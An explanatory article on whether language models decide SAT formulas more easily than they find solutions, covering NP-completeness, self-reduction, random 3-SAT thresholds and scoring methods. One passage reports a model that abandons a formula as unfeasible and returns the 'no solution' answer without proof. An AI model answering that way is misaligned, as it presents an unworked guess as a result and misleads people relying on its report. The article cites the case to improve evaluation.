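# Yes/no questions and solution finding on NP-complete problems as a test of language-model reasoning

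## Satisfiability problems and the two ways of asking them

The Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula comes out true. It holds a central place in the theory of computational difficulty, and in recent years researchers have also used it to test how well language models reason. A small example has three variables, a, b and c:

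(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c)

∨ stands for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". An examiner can ask a person or a language model about this formula in two ways. In the decision form, the examiner asks whether any choice of values makes the formula true, and the correct answer is "yes". In the search form, the examiner asks for such a choice, or for a statement that none exists. One correct answer is "a true, b false, c false".

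Anyone who gives that solution has also answered the decision form, because it proves that a solution exists. But a respondent can answer the decision form correctly without knowing a solution. They may say "yes" on the hunch that five short conditions seldom conflict, then offer a true, b true, c false, which breaks the third bracket. In complexity theory, the two forms are equally hard up to a polynomial factor, yet several experiments have found that language models score higher on the decision form. The decision-search gap is the difference between a model's scores on the two forms for the same formulas.

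A literal is a variable or its negation, such as b or ¬b. A clause links literals with "or", and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) links clauses with "and". Every logical formula has an equivalent in CNF. An assignment sets every variable to true or false. It satisfies a clause if it makes at least one of the clause's literals true, and it satisfies the formula if it satisfies every clause. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment satisfies it, and unsatisfiable otherwise. In 3-SAT, every clause has three literals, as in the example.

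The example formula is true if and only if exactly one of its three variables is true. Three of the eight possible assignments meet that condition, so the formula's satisfiability ratio, the share of assignments that satisfy it, is 3/8.

### Deciding, finding and checking

The phrase "solving SAT" can refer to three different tasks. Deciding means saying whether a satisfying assignment exists, finding means producing one, and checking means testing a proposed assignment against the formula. Checking is by far the easiest. For example, to check the assignment a true, b false, c false, one reads the five clauses in turn and finds a true literal in each (a, ¬c, ¬b, a, ¬b). The work grows in proportion to the formula's length, however hard the assignment was to find.

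In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) test deciding and finding separately. Their decision problem requires a "yes" or "no". Their search problem requires a satisfying assignment if one exists and "no" otherwise. The correct answer for an unsatisfiable formula is therefore "no" in both forms, and the search form requires more than the decision form only when the formula is satisfiable.

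The tasks also differ in what an examiner needs to mark them. A few lines of code can check a proposed assignment without a known solution to compare it with. A bare "yes" or "no" cannot be checked on its own, so the examiner must already know the correct answer, usually from a conventional solver.

### NP-completeness

Theorists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which every "yes" has a short witness, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For SAT, a satisfying assignment is a witness.

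Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives a different example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): an employee of Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can easily check a proposed group by looking up each of its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of that size.

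A "no" answer can't be proved by showing a satisfying assignment, because an unsatisfiable formula has none. The simplest proof goes through all 2ⁿ assignments to the formula's n variables and identifies a clause that each one violates. That takes eight steps for three variables and about 38 billion trillion for 75. Shorter proofs often exist. For example, if a long formula contains all eight possible clauses on the same three variables, those clauses are enough to prove it unsatisfiable, since each excludes one of the eight combinations of values. But nobody has found a type of proof that stays short for every unsatisfiable formula, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

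A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently proved that SAT is NP-complete. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, but 2-SAT, with two literals per clause, has a fast algorithm. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of NP-complete problems. Because they translate into one another, a fast algorithm for one would yield fast algorithms for all of them. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, still open in December 2026. Fortnow believes that none exists, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96 percent confident of the same view.

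Theorists also used to make a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time for 3-SAT grows as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. AI models at two companies refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a method that runs faster than every such bound and also counts the satisfying assignments. OpenAI announced its own algorithm in the same week. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, argue that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible, namely that no algorithm reduces the exponent from n to a smaller fixed power of n, such as n to the 0.99.

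None of this changes what a computer can do with a formula of realistic size. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of Anthropic's kind gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in any computer's memory. The formulas in language-model experiments have between three and a few hundred variables.

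### Backtracking search

Most practical SAT solvers build on backtracking search. The solver picks a variable and gives it a value. It then removes the clauses this value satisfies and deletes any literals it makes false from the other clauses. When a clause has only one literal left, that literal must be true, so the solver sets it immediately (unit propagation). When a clause has no literals left, the solver has reached a conflict, so it returns to an earlier choice and tries the other value.

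Suppose the program starts on the example formula by setting a to true. The first and fourth clauses drop out, which leaves (b ∨ ¬c), (¬b ∨ c) and (¬b ∨ ¬c). If it then sets b to true, the last two clauses shrink to c and ¬c, which conflict. It backtracks and sets b to false, the first of the three clauses shrinks to ¬c, and the search ends with a true, b false and c false. If every branch had ended in conflict, the program would have proved the formula unsatisfiable. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) explains that modern solvers also derive a new clause after a conflict, which records its cause and keeps them from repeating the same mistake elsewhere in the search.

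A solver of this type reports "satisfiable" only after it has built a satisfying assignment, so it has no decision-search gap.

### Random 3-SAT and its threshold

NP-completeness concerns the hardest formulas of each size, but many formulas that arise in practice are easy. According to *Some Results on Random Mixed SAT Problems* (2023), researchers spent almost a decade without a clear way to produce hard ones. Random 3-SAT turned out to provide them. The experimenter fixes the number of variables, n, and draws m clauses at random. Each clause contains three different variables, each negated with probability 1/2. The most important quantity is the clause density, m/n.

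Every added clause excludes one eighth of all assignments. The average number of satisfying assignments is therefore 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ, which falls below one at a density of about 5.19. Far above that density, almost every formula must be unsatisfiable. Most formulas already become unsatisfiable at a lower density, because a minority with very many solutions raises the average. With 75 variables and 320 clauses, a density of 4.27, the average is about 10,000 satisfying assignments per formula, although around half of such formulas have none.

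In very large formulas, the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is abrupt. Panchenko (2026) recounts the history of the proof in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*. In 1992, Chvátal and Reed conjectured that there is a fixed threshold density, below which nearly all formulas are satisfiable and above which nearly none are. Friedgut later proved that the transition narrows as n increases, but left open whether its location keeps shifting. Carenini ruled this out in 2026, and OpenAI gave another proof.

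The figure of 4.267 comes from Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina's *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method*, which calculated thresholds with a technique from the physics of disordered materials. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, proved that the 3-SAT threshold is no higher than the physicists' value of 4.26678, but it has not been proved that the threshold is no lower.

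Formulas near the same density are also the hardest for solvers. Zhang and colleagues ran MiniSat, a standard solver, on random formulas with 75 variables and counted the choices it made. The median count was low at small densities, peaked near 4.26 and fell again beyond it. Hazra and colleagues show the same easy-hard-easy curve for running time. At low density, solutions are plentiful and most early choices can be part of one. At high density, a wrong choice leads to a conflict within a few steps, so the solver can discard whole branches quickly. Near the threshold, solutions are scarce or absent, and a wrong choice tends to produce a conflict only after many further choices.

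The figure of 4.267 describes the limit of ever larger formulas. In small formulas, the transition is gradual and its midpoint is at a different density. The difference is extreme with three variables, where a formula stays satisfiable until it contains all eight possible clauses. That takes about 22 random draws on average if repeats count, which is a density above 7. Hazra and colleagues, whose largest formulas have ten variables, therefore define their hard region as the range of densities where both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas occur.

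The easy-hard-easy curve also depends on this way of drawing formulas. In *Single-solution Random 3-SAT Instances*, Žnidarič tested several algorithms on formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment and found that running time rose as the density fell, with no easy-hard-easy curve. Density alone is therefore an incomplete guide to difficulty, and studies need to report the satisfiability ratio alongside it.

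### Putting a formula to a language model

Random formulas are convenient for testing language models because an experimenter can generate new ones at will, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training, and a solver can label each one correctly. The formula can be written as text in several ways. One is a list of integers, where each number stands for a variable and a minus sign for negation, so the example begins [1, 2, 3], [-1, 2, -3]. Zhang and colleagues paste the formula into the prompt as CNF text.

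Hazra and colleagues also use integer lists, but their main version is a story about ordering food. Each variable becomes a dish and each clause a guest. The second clause of the example, (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c), might become a guest who likes rice and dislikes soup and fish. A guest is satisfied if the order includes a dish they like or leaves out a dish they dislike. The model has to find an order that satisfies every guest, or return two empty lists if there is none. The logic is the same as in the integer list, but the model has to recognise it in the story.

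Studies also differ in what they ask the model to provide. Hazra and colleagues pose the decision and search forms as separate tasks. In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues use a single prompt to ask for the verdict, the number of choices and conflicts along the way, and the value of each variable if the formula is satisfiable. Answering that prompt differs from answering a plain yes/no question because the prompt also asks for a solution.

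What a language model can solve also depends on what it writes before it answers. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes out before its answer, so it can use a partial assignment written in one step in the next. Hazra and colleagues summarise the theory behind this. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, cannot solve even 2-SAT in general if it must answer immediately. With a chain of T steps, it can in principle compute whatever a logical circuit of size T computes. A chain of polynomial length is therefore enough for 2-SAT, but it is not known to be enough for every 3-SAT formula.

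A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Of these models, Hazra and colleagues study DeepSeek R1 most closely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Given the decision form of a problem, a reasoning model may work out a complete assignment in its chain and then print only "yes", or it may print "yes" after an unfinished search. Telling these cases apart requires access to the chain. This is partly why Hazra and colleagues chose R1, since in early 2025 the makers of other leading reasoning models either hid the chain or displayed it only in a web interface.

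## Why deciding and finding are equally hard in theory

A decider is any procedure that answers the decision form. If a decider is always right, a short program can find a satisfying assignment by running the decider on a series of smaller and smaller formulas. This is why complexity theory treats the two forms as equally hard. The argument depends on conditions that a language model may not meet, above all that the decider never makes a mistake.

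### The search class FNP

NP contains only yes/no problems, such as deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment (the decision form of SAT). Finding such an assignment (the search form) belongs to a companion class, FNP, where the F stands for "function". Both classes use the same quickly checkable witnesses. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether an instance has a witness, and solving the matching FNP problem means finding one or reporting that none exists.

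Bellare and Goldwasser (1992) point out in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* that a single yes/no problem can have many search problems, because different kinds of evidence can prove the same "yes". For example, a factor proves that a number is composite, and so does the record of a failed primality test, which reveals no factor.

Hazra and colleagues label the decision form "NP-complete" and the search form "NP-hard". The labels are correct, but they can suggest that the search form is harder. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and belongs to NP. The decision form of SAT is therefore NP-hard too, and the only reason the search form is not called NP-complete is that it is not a yes/no question.

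"NP-hard" sets a lower limit on a problem's difficulty but no upper limit, so the term also covers problems that no algorithm can solve. The search form of SAT does have an upper limit, because a polynomial-time program can solve it by calling a SAT decider. Theorists call NP-hard problems with this upper limit NP-equivalent, which would be a more informative label for the search form of SAT.

### From a decider to a solution

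One half of the equivalence is immediate, since a correct answer to the search form also settles the decision form. The other half requires a self-reduction, a procedure that finds a solution by asking yes/no questions about smaller versions of the same problem. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, sets out the standard one for SAT, which works as follows:

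1. Ask the decider whether the formula is satisfiable. If it answers "no", report that no solution exists and stop.
2. Set the first variable to true, simplify the formula and ask whether the result is satisfiable. If the answer is "yes", keep the value. If it is "no", set the variable to false. This needs no further question, because the formula has a solution and none of its solutions makes the variable true.
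3. Keep that value and treat the next variable in the same way, until every variable has a value.

Take a formula with three variables and six clauses:

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

The last four clauses join ¬x₁ to every combination of signs for x₂ and x₃. The procedure asks four questions:

| Query | Values under test | Clauses that remain | Answer | Result |
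|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | all six | yes | a solution exists |
| 2 | x₁ true | (x₂ ∨ x₃), (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃), (¬x₂ ∨ x₃), (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) | no | x₁ is false |
| 3 | x₁ false, x₂ true | (x₃) | yes | x₂ is true |
| 4 | x₁ false, x₂ true, x₃ true | none | yes | x₃ is true |

The result is x₁ false, x₂ true, x₃ true. The formula has one other solution, with x₂ false, and Hadzilacos's version of the procedure would return that one because it tries false before true.

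A formula with n variables takes at most n + 1 queries. For 75 variables, that is at most 76 queries, compared with 38 billion trillion possible assignments. The program also has to rewrite the formula as it goes, but Hadzilacos shows that this work grows no faster than the square of the formula's length, if each query counts as one step.

Unlike a backtracking solver, the self-reduction never undoes a choice, because the decider's answer immediately shows whether a value is wrong. The only hard part of the search is therefore computing the decider's answers, and the rest of the program is simple bookkeeping.

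Equivalence up to a polynomial factor still allows a real difference in work, since finding takes n + 1 queries and deciding takes one. Theorists doubt that anyone can remove this overhead entirely. Naik, Regan and Sivakumar proved that if a procedure could use a SAT decider to find satisfying assignments in quasi-linear time, which is only slightly more than it takes to read the formula, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm. That would be far faster than the 3-SAT algorithms known in October 2026, and it would refute even the weaker hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues still consider plausible.

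### Every other NP-complete problem

The equivalence holds for every NP-complete problem. Bellare and Goldwasser call this one of the most basic facts in the theory of computation, and say it follows from the self-reduction for SAT, the definition of NP-completeness and a feature of Cook's 1971 proof.

Fortnow's problem of finding a group of mutual friends in a network shows how these fit together, if the required size of the group is part of the input. Suppose someone has a decider for this problem and wants to find a group. They can use Cook's proof to translate the network into a logical formula whose satisfying assignments each encode a group, then use the self-reduction to find a satisfying assignment. The self-reduction needs to check whether certain formulas are satisfiable, but the decider takes only networks as input. Because the friends problem is NP-complete, they can translate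 each question about a formula into a question about another network, which the decider can answer.

Many problems also have a direct method that avoids formulas. For the friends problem, the program deletes one user and checks whether the network still contains a group of 300. If it does, the user stays out; otherwise, the program puts the user back. Once it has tried every user, only the 300 members of one group remain.

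Hadzilacos extends the idea to problems that ask for the best solution. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the cheapest tour through a set of cities, and the yes/no question is whether any tour costs at most b. A program can find the lowest possible cost by repeatedly halving the range of possible values for b, then ask more yes/no questions to build a tour with that cost. Raising b one unit at a time would be too slow, because the costs can be exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write them.

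### A decider that makes mistakes

Suppose a decider answers each query correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On a satisfiable formula with nine variables, the self-reduction makes ten queries, and the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With 99 variables, it makes 100 queries, and the chance that all the answers are right is about 0.006.

These figures are lower bounds on the chance of finding a solution, because the procedure can still find one after some wrong answers. In the worked example, a wrong "no" to the third query would set x₂ to false, which also leads to a solution. Only the other three answers have to be right, so the procedure succeeds with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86, compared with the general bound of 0.81 for four queries.

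A wrong "yes" does more damage than a wrong "no", because once the decider answers "yes" to an unsatisfiable formula, no later step can lead to a solution. After a wrong "no", the other value of the variable may still work. Yes-bias, a tendency to call formulas satisfiable whether or not they are, is therefore especially harmful here. A decider that always answers "yes" makes the procedure set every variable to true.

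Independence is a strong assumption, since successive queries share most of their clauses and the same feature may cause the decider to err each time. Without it, the best general upper bound on the chance of failure is the sum of the error rates. At a 5 percent error rate per query, this bound guarantees success at least half the time for ten queries and guarantees nothing for twenty or more.

The procedure's one safeguard is that a program can easily check the final assignment. If the assignment fails, the program can start again, perhaps with the variables in a different order. If errors are independent between runs, five runs of ten queries each find a solution with probability of at least about 0.99. With a hundred queries per run, reaching 0.95 by the same bound takes about 500 runs, or 50,000 queries.

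Repeating each query and taking the majority answer takes much less work, and is a standard technique that Bellare and Goldwasser use for randomised deciders. Five votes per query reduce the error rate from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent. A hundred queries then require 500 answers and all come out right with probability 0.89. But this too requires independent errors. More votes won't help if something in a formula misleads a model every time.

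An assignment that passes the check proves the formula satisfiable, even if the decider is unreliable, but repeated failures don't prove it unsatisfiable, because the decider may be poor.

Another reason not to take a decider's test score as its error rate on each query is that the queries are a different kind of formula from those in the test. In a random 3-SAT formula with 75 variables and 320 clauses, which is close to the threshold, each variable occurs in about 13 clauses. Giving one variable a value satisfies about half of these and shortens the rest to two literals, so the next query has about 307 clauses of three literals and six of two. After several dozen steps, most of the clauses are gone, and most of those that remain have only one or two literals. These late queries are easy for a conventional solver, but they no longer resemble random 3-SAT. A model that does well on the original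 formulas could do better or worse on them, so its accuracy on these queries would need to be measured separately.

### Deciders that are right on average

Theorists ran into a similar difficulty when they studied algorithms that work on most inputs rather than all. Ben-David, Chor and colleagues (1989), in *On the Theory of Average Case Complexity*, observed that the standard self-reduction fails here because its queries are too rare among the possible inputs. Halfway through a formula with 75 variables, for example, the procedure checks whether a solution exists that begins with one particular sequence of 37 values, out of 2³⁷ (about 137 billion) possible sequences. A decider could answer that query wrongly for every formula and still have an almost perfect average score.

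*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) describes how this could happen. The program puts all possible witnesses in alphabetical order and searches for the first valid one by repeatedly halving the range. If the decider errs only on queries near that witness, it makes few errors, but the later steps of the search depend on those answers. The program then recovers the first few bits of the witness and gets no reliable information about the rest.

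Ben-David and colleagues avoid the problem in two steps. They first add a random condition meant to leave just one solution. It gives every possible solution a random-looking label of k bits and keeps only the solutions with one particular label. If the number of labels is close to the number of solutions, there is a fair chance that exactly one survives. Nobody knows the number of solutions in advance, so the program tries every k. It then asks, for each bit of the solution, whether a surviving solution has a 1 in that position. These queries contain no long sequence of earlier choices, so none of them is much rarer than the instance itself.

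This still requires a highly accurate decider. Bogdanov and Trevisan calculate that if each witness is unique and has m bits, a decider that is right on a fraction 1 − δ/m of the queries lets the program find witnesses for a fraction 1 − δ of the instances that have one. To find witnesses for 95 percent of these instances when m is 75, the decider must be right on 99.93 percent of the queries.

The repaired equivalence also applies to NP as a whole. If every problem in NP is easy to decide on average for uniformly random inputs, then every one is also easy to search on average for such inputs. But this does not mean that a good decider for random 3-SAT can be turned into a good solution finder for it. The queries in the second step include the random condition on labels, so they belong to a different problem, and the decider may never have been given anything like them.

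### Problems outside the equivalence

For problems in NP that are not NP-complete, finding a solution can be harder than deciding whether one exists, even with a perfect decider. The clearest examples are total search problems, in which every instance has a solution. These problems form the class TFNP, for "total FNP". Suppose a program gives each of a billion people one of 999 million numbers. Two people must share a number, so the answer to "do any two people share one?" is always "yes". But nobody knows a fast general method for finding such a pair when the number of people is exponential in the length of the program.

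If an examiner includes only satisfiable formulas in a set of satisfiability problems, the answer to the decision form is always "yes", but the search form remains just as hard.

Factoring is a related case. Hadzilacos notes that a polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether a number has factors other than 1 and itself, but nobody knows one that finds them on a conventional computer. This gap depends on which yes/no question is asked. If the question is instead whether the number has a factor between 2 and k, a fast algorithm for answering it could also be used to find a factor quickly, by repeatedly halving the range of k.

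It is not clear whether every total search problem has a yes/no question of this kind. Cook, Edmonds, Impagliazzo and their co-authors studied a hypothetical setting in which all algorithms can consult the same black box, and found total search problems there that are not equivalent to any decision problem. Such results do not settle what happens without the black box, but they rule out any proof of equivalence that would work with every black box, as many standard proofs do.

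Total search problems are probably not as hard as SAT. The University of Oxford's *Search problems, and total search problems* (2022) gives a short argument for this, which it credits to Megiddo and Papadimitriou. If the search form of SAT could be translated into a total problem, an unsatisfiable formula would become an instance with a solution, and that solution would translate back into the answer "no". Anyone could check the solution quickly, so every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

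Every instance of a total problem has a solution, so the yes/no question is trivial. Bellare and Goldwasser showed that, under a version of P ≠ NP for much longer running times, NP contains a problem that is hard to decide and harder still to search, whatever kind of witness one accepts. Their assumption is that some yes/no problem can't be solved in doubly exponential time, even though its "yes" answers can be checked in doubly exponential time.

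From this they construct a problem in NP that has no fast algorithm and very few "yes" instances. Among all inputs of up to n symbols, only about log n are candidates for a "yes", and a fast test identifies them. Suppose a fast procedure could find witnesses with the help of a decider. A program could then run this procedure without the decider. Whenever the procedure calls the decider on an input that is not a candidate, the program uses "no" as the answer. When the input is a candidate, the program branches to try both answers. Because there are so few candidates, the number of branches stays polynomial. If the original input has a witness, the branch with all the right answers will find it, and the program can check it. The program would therefore solve the problem quickly, which contradicts the fact that the problem has no fast algorithm. So no such procedure exists, and finding is harder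 than deciding for this problem.

This result does not affect SAT, since the problem Bellare and Goldwasser construct cannot be NP-complete. They also suggest a more natural candidate, quadratic residuosity, which asks whether a number x leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by N. For example, 15 qualifies for N = 77, because 13² = 169 = 2 × 77 + 15. The obvious witness is the number being squared, here 13. Anyone who could find such witnesses in general could also factor N, and nobody knows how to factor N using only answers to the yes/no question.

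The equivalence may also fail for problems with much longer solutions. Impagliazzo and Tardos described a black-box setting in which exponential time is enough to decide every problem whose "yes" answers can be verified in exponential time, but not enough to find all the witnesses. *Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Revisited* (Buhrman, Fortnow and Laplante, 2001) gives a simpler proof. Self-reduction doesn't help here because the witnesses can be exponentially long. A query containing half of such a witness is also exponentially long, so a decider whose running time is exponential in the length of its input would take doubly exponential time to answer it.

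For SAT, the equivalence depends on asking questions one after another. Each query in the self-reduction includes the values settled by earlier answers, so the program cannot ask them all at once. In *Are Search and Decision Problems Computationally Equivalent?*, Karp, Upfal and Wigderson (1985) answer yes for ordinary step-by-step computation but consider the answer unclear for fast parallel computation. Buhrman and colleagues describe a black-box setting in which no fast procedure can find satisfying assignments if it must fix all its queries in advance. The method of Ben-David and colleagues can ask all its queries at once, but it relies on randomness.

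### A model that answers once

In a typical experiment, a language model answers the decision form and the search form of each formula once. The theorem does not imply equal scores on such a test, because it assumes a decider that is right on every formula and a program that can call it n + 1 times. A model given the search form has no such decider and must work out its answer in a single response, perhaps with a chain of thought.

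A gap between the two scores is therefore compatible with the theorem, and it does not by itself show that the model's yes/no answers are guesses. Suppose a model judges each formula correctly with probability 0.95 and finds solutions by working through the self-reduction in its chain of thought. On satisfiable formulas with nine variables, it would score 95 percent on the decision form and could score as low as 60 percent on the search form. The gap would be 35 points even though the model uses the same ability for both tasks.

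The theorem provides a stricter test of the yes/no answers. If a model could correctly decide every formula, including the smaller ones made by fixing variables, a short program could find a solution to any satisfiable formula with n variables in n + 1 separate calls to the model. An experimenter can run this program and check the assignment it produces. If the formula is satisfiable and the check fails, at least one of the model's answers was wrong, even if its answer for the original formula was right.

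The easy half of the equivalence, that finding a solution also answers the yes/no question, applies to single answers because it needs no extra calls. A model that used the same method for both prompts should therefore do at least as well on the decision form, apart from chance variation. If it does clearly better on the search form, the wording of the prompt must have changed how it works on the formula.

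## Scoring yes/no answers against solutions

A gap between the two scores can also come from how the answers are marked. A yes/no question has only two possible answers, so a model that fails to solve a formula still has a good chance of being right, but it has almost no chance of writing out a correct assignment.

### Credit for guessing

Suppose a test has 100 formulas, half of them satisfiable, and a model solves 40 percent of each half, either by finding a satisfying assignment or by ruling out every assignment. On the other 60 formulas, it guesses yes or no at random in the decision form and writes down arbitrary values in the search form. About 30 of the yes/no guesses are right, so the decision score is about 70 percent. In the search form, the model finds valid assignments for 20 of the 50 satisfiable formulas, a score of 40 percent. The scores differ by about 30 points, although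 the model solved the same formulas both times.

The standard correction for guessing estimates the share of formulas a model solves from its decision score. If the model solves a share k of the formulas and guesses the rest correctly with probability g, its decision score is d = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (d − g)/(1 − g). If it guesses by coin flip, g is one half and k is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Here that is 70 − 30 = 40 percent, the same as the search score.

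The accuracy of guesses, g, need not be one half. Serrano, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Satisfied*, trained a network that predicts whether competition formulas are satisfiable with about 60 percent accuracy, without ever producing an assignment. If a language model guessed that well on the formulas it could not solve, a decision score of 70 percent would mean that it had solved only 25 percent of the formulas.

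In random 3-SAT, the guess rate also changes with clause density. Formulas with 10 variables and a density of 2 have 20 clauses, and nearly all are satisfiable, so always answering "yes" scores close to 100 percent. A random assignment satisfies all 20 clauses with probability (7/8)²⁰, or about 7 percent. With 43 clauses, near the satisfiability threshold, a random assignment works about 0.3 percent of the time. At this density, "yes" is right for about half of large formulas and for more than half of 10-variable formulas, because small formulas reach a higher density before half of them are unsatisfiable.

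A model that found no solutions and always answered "yes" would therefore have a gap of about 93 points at density 2 and a smaller one near the threshold, so a graph of raw gaps against density partly reflects changes in the guess rate.

### One reply or two

Some experiments take both scores from a single reply. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns formulas into story puzzles and asks for a verdict with supporting reasoning, which must include an assignment if the verdict is "satisfiable". It assesses the reasoning only if the verdict is right. Zhang and colleagues also ask for a verdict and an assignment in one prompt.

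With this design, the search score cannot exceed the decision score, because every success in the search form also counts as a success in the decision form. Suppose a model calls 45 of 50 satisfiable formulas satisfiable and supplies a valid assignment for 30 of them. It scores 90 percent on the decision form and 60 percent on the search form. Because any gap must favor the decision form, its existence is weak evidence that deciding is easier for the model. Its size is more informative, since it shows how often a correct "yes" came without a working solution.

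Either score can be higher when the yes/no question and the request for a solution are in separate prompts. Hazra and colleagues use separate prompts, and so does *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a set of tasks built on satisfiability formulas. The model works on each formula twice, and a request for an assignment may lead it to search more carefully than a yes/no question does. The two replies can also differ by chance, because most models generate text partly at random. If a model decides a formula correctly and then fails to solve it, the experimenter needs to know how often its answers change when the same prompt is repeated.

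A third design mixes the two standards. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) accepts "satisfiable" only if the model also gives an assignment that a solver verifies, but accepts "unsatisfiable" on the verdict alone. At difficulty levels where it solved some satisfiable formulas and failed on others, Meta's Llama3-70B scored 52.6 percent on satisfiable formulas and 15.9 percent on unsatisfiable ones. The marking can't explain the lower score on unsatisfiable formulas, since those were marked more leniently.

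How the assignment is checked also matters. Wei and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, translate the reasoning into an assignment and test it against the formula, and they reviewed a sample of its judgments by hand. A step like this is hard to avoid when the solution is part of a story. If the reply lists a value for each variable, a short program can check it without error.

### A correct "no" in the search form

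If a correct "no" to an unsatisfiable formula earns credit, guessing raises the score in the search form as well. The table uses the model that solves 40 percent of each half of a balanced test and changes only what it does with the formulas it has not solved.

| Reply to unsolved formulas | Decision score, all formulas | Search score, satisfiable formulas only | Search score, all formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
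| "yes", or an invalid assignment | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| "no" | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| a coin toss between these two | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| no answer | 40% | 40% | 40% |

For the same ability, the gap can be 30 points, 15 points or zero, depending on the default reply and on which formulas the search score includes. Only the search score over satisfiable formulas is the same in every case.

*Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their 2025 study, drew its test from 60,000 formulas, of which 39,909 were satisfiable. On the full set, always answering "yes" would score 66.5 percent in the decision form, while always answering "no" would score 33.5 percent in both forms. At high densities, where almost every formula is unsatisfiable, always answering "no" would score close to 100 percent in both.

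Language models sometimes answer "no" without working through the problem. In the 2025 study, Hazra and colleagues show a reply to a 10-variable formula in which the model sets one variable, writes that solving the problem by hand is unfeasible, and returns an empty dictionary, which the prompt reserves for formulas without a solution. If a formula is unsatisfiable, this reply earns the same credit as a complete proof.

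The remedy is to report results for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas separately. For satisfiable formulas, the search score is the share for which the model gives a valid assignment. For unsatisfiable ones, the useful figures are how often the model answers that no solution exists and how often it gives an invalid assignment instead.

### Skewed sets and summary statistics

Many studies summarise yes/no answers with statistics from machine learning. Recall on satisfiable formulas is the share of them that the model calls satisfiable, and recall on unsatisfiable formulas is the share of those that it calls unsatisfiable. Precision is the share of "satisfiable" verdicts that are right. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

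Precision and F1 depend heavily on the share of formulas that are satisfiable. Suppose a model is right on 70 percent of satisfiable formulas and 70 percent of unsatisfiable ones. On a balanced set, its accuracy, precision and F1 score are all 70 percent. If 90 percent of the formulas are satisfiable, the same model has a precision of 95 percent and an F1 score of 81 percent. Always answering "yes" on that set would give a higher F1 score of 95 percent.

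The Matthews correlation coefficient is meant to be more robust. It uses all four counts of right and wrong verdicts, where TP and TN are the correct "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" verdicts and FP and FN are the incorrect ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, and random guessing gives about 0. But it also depends on the mix of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. For the model above, it is 0.40 on the balanced set and 0.25 on the skewed one. If all the formulas have the same status, or the model gives the same verdict every time, the denominator is zero and the coefficient is undefined. Zhang and colleagues had this problem at many densities, because at any density far from the threshold, nearly all random formulas have the same status.

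They also object that negative values are hard to interpret. This complaint seems weaker. A negative value means the verdicts were worse than chance, and with 140 formulas, random guessing alone produces values between about −0.17 and 0.17 in most tests.

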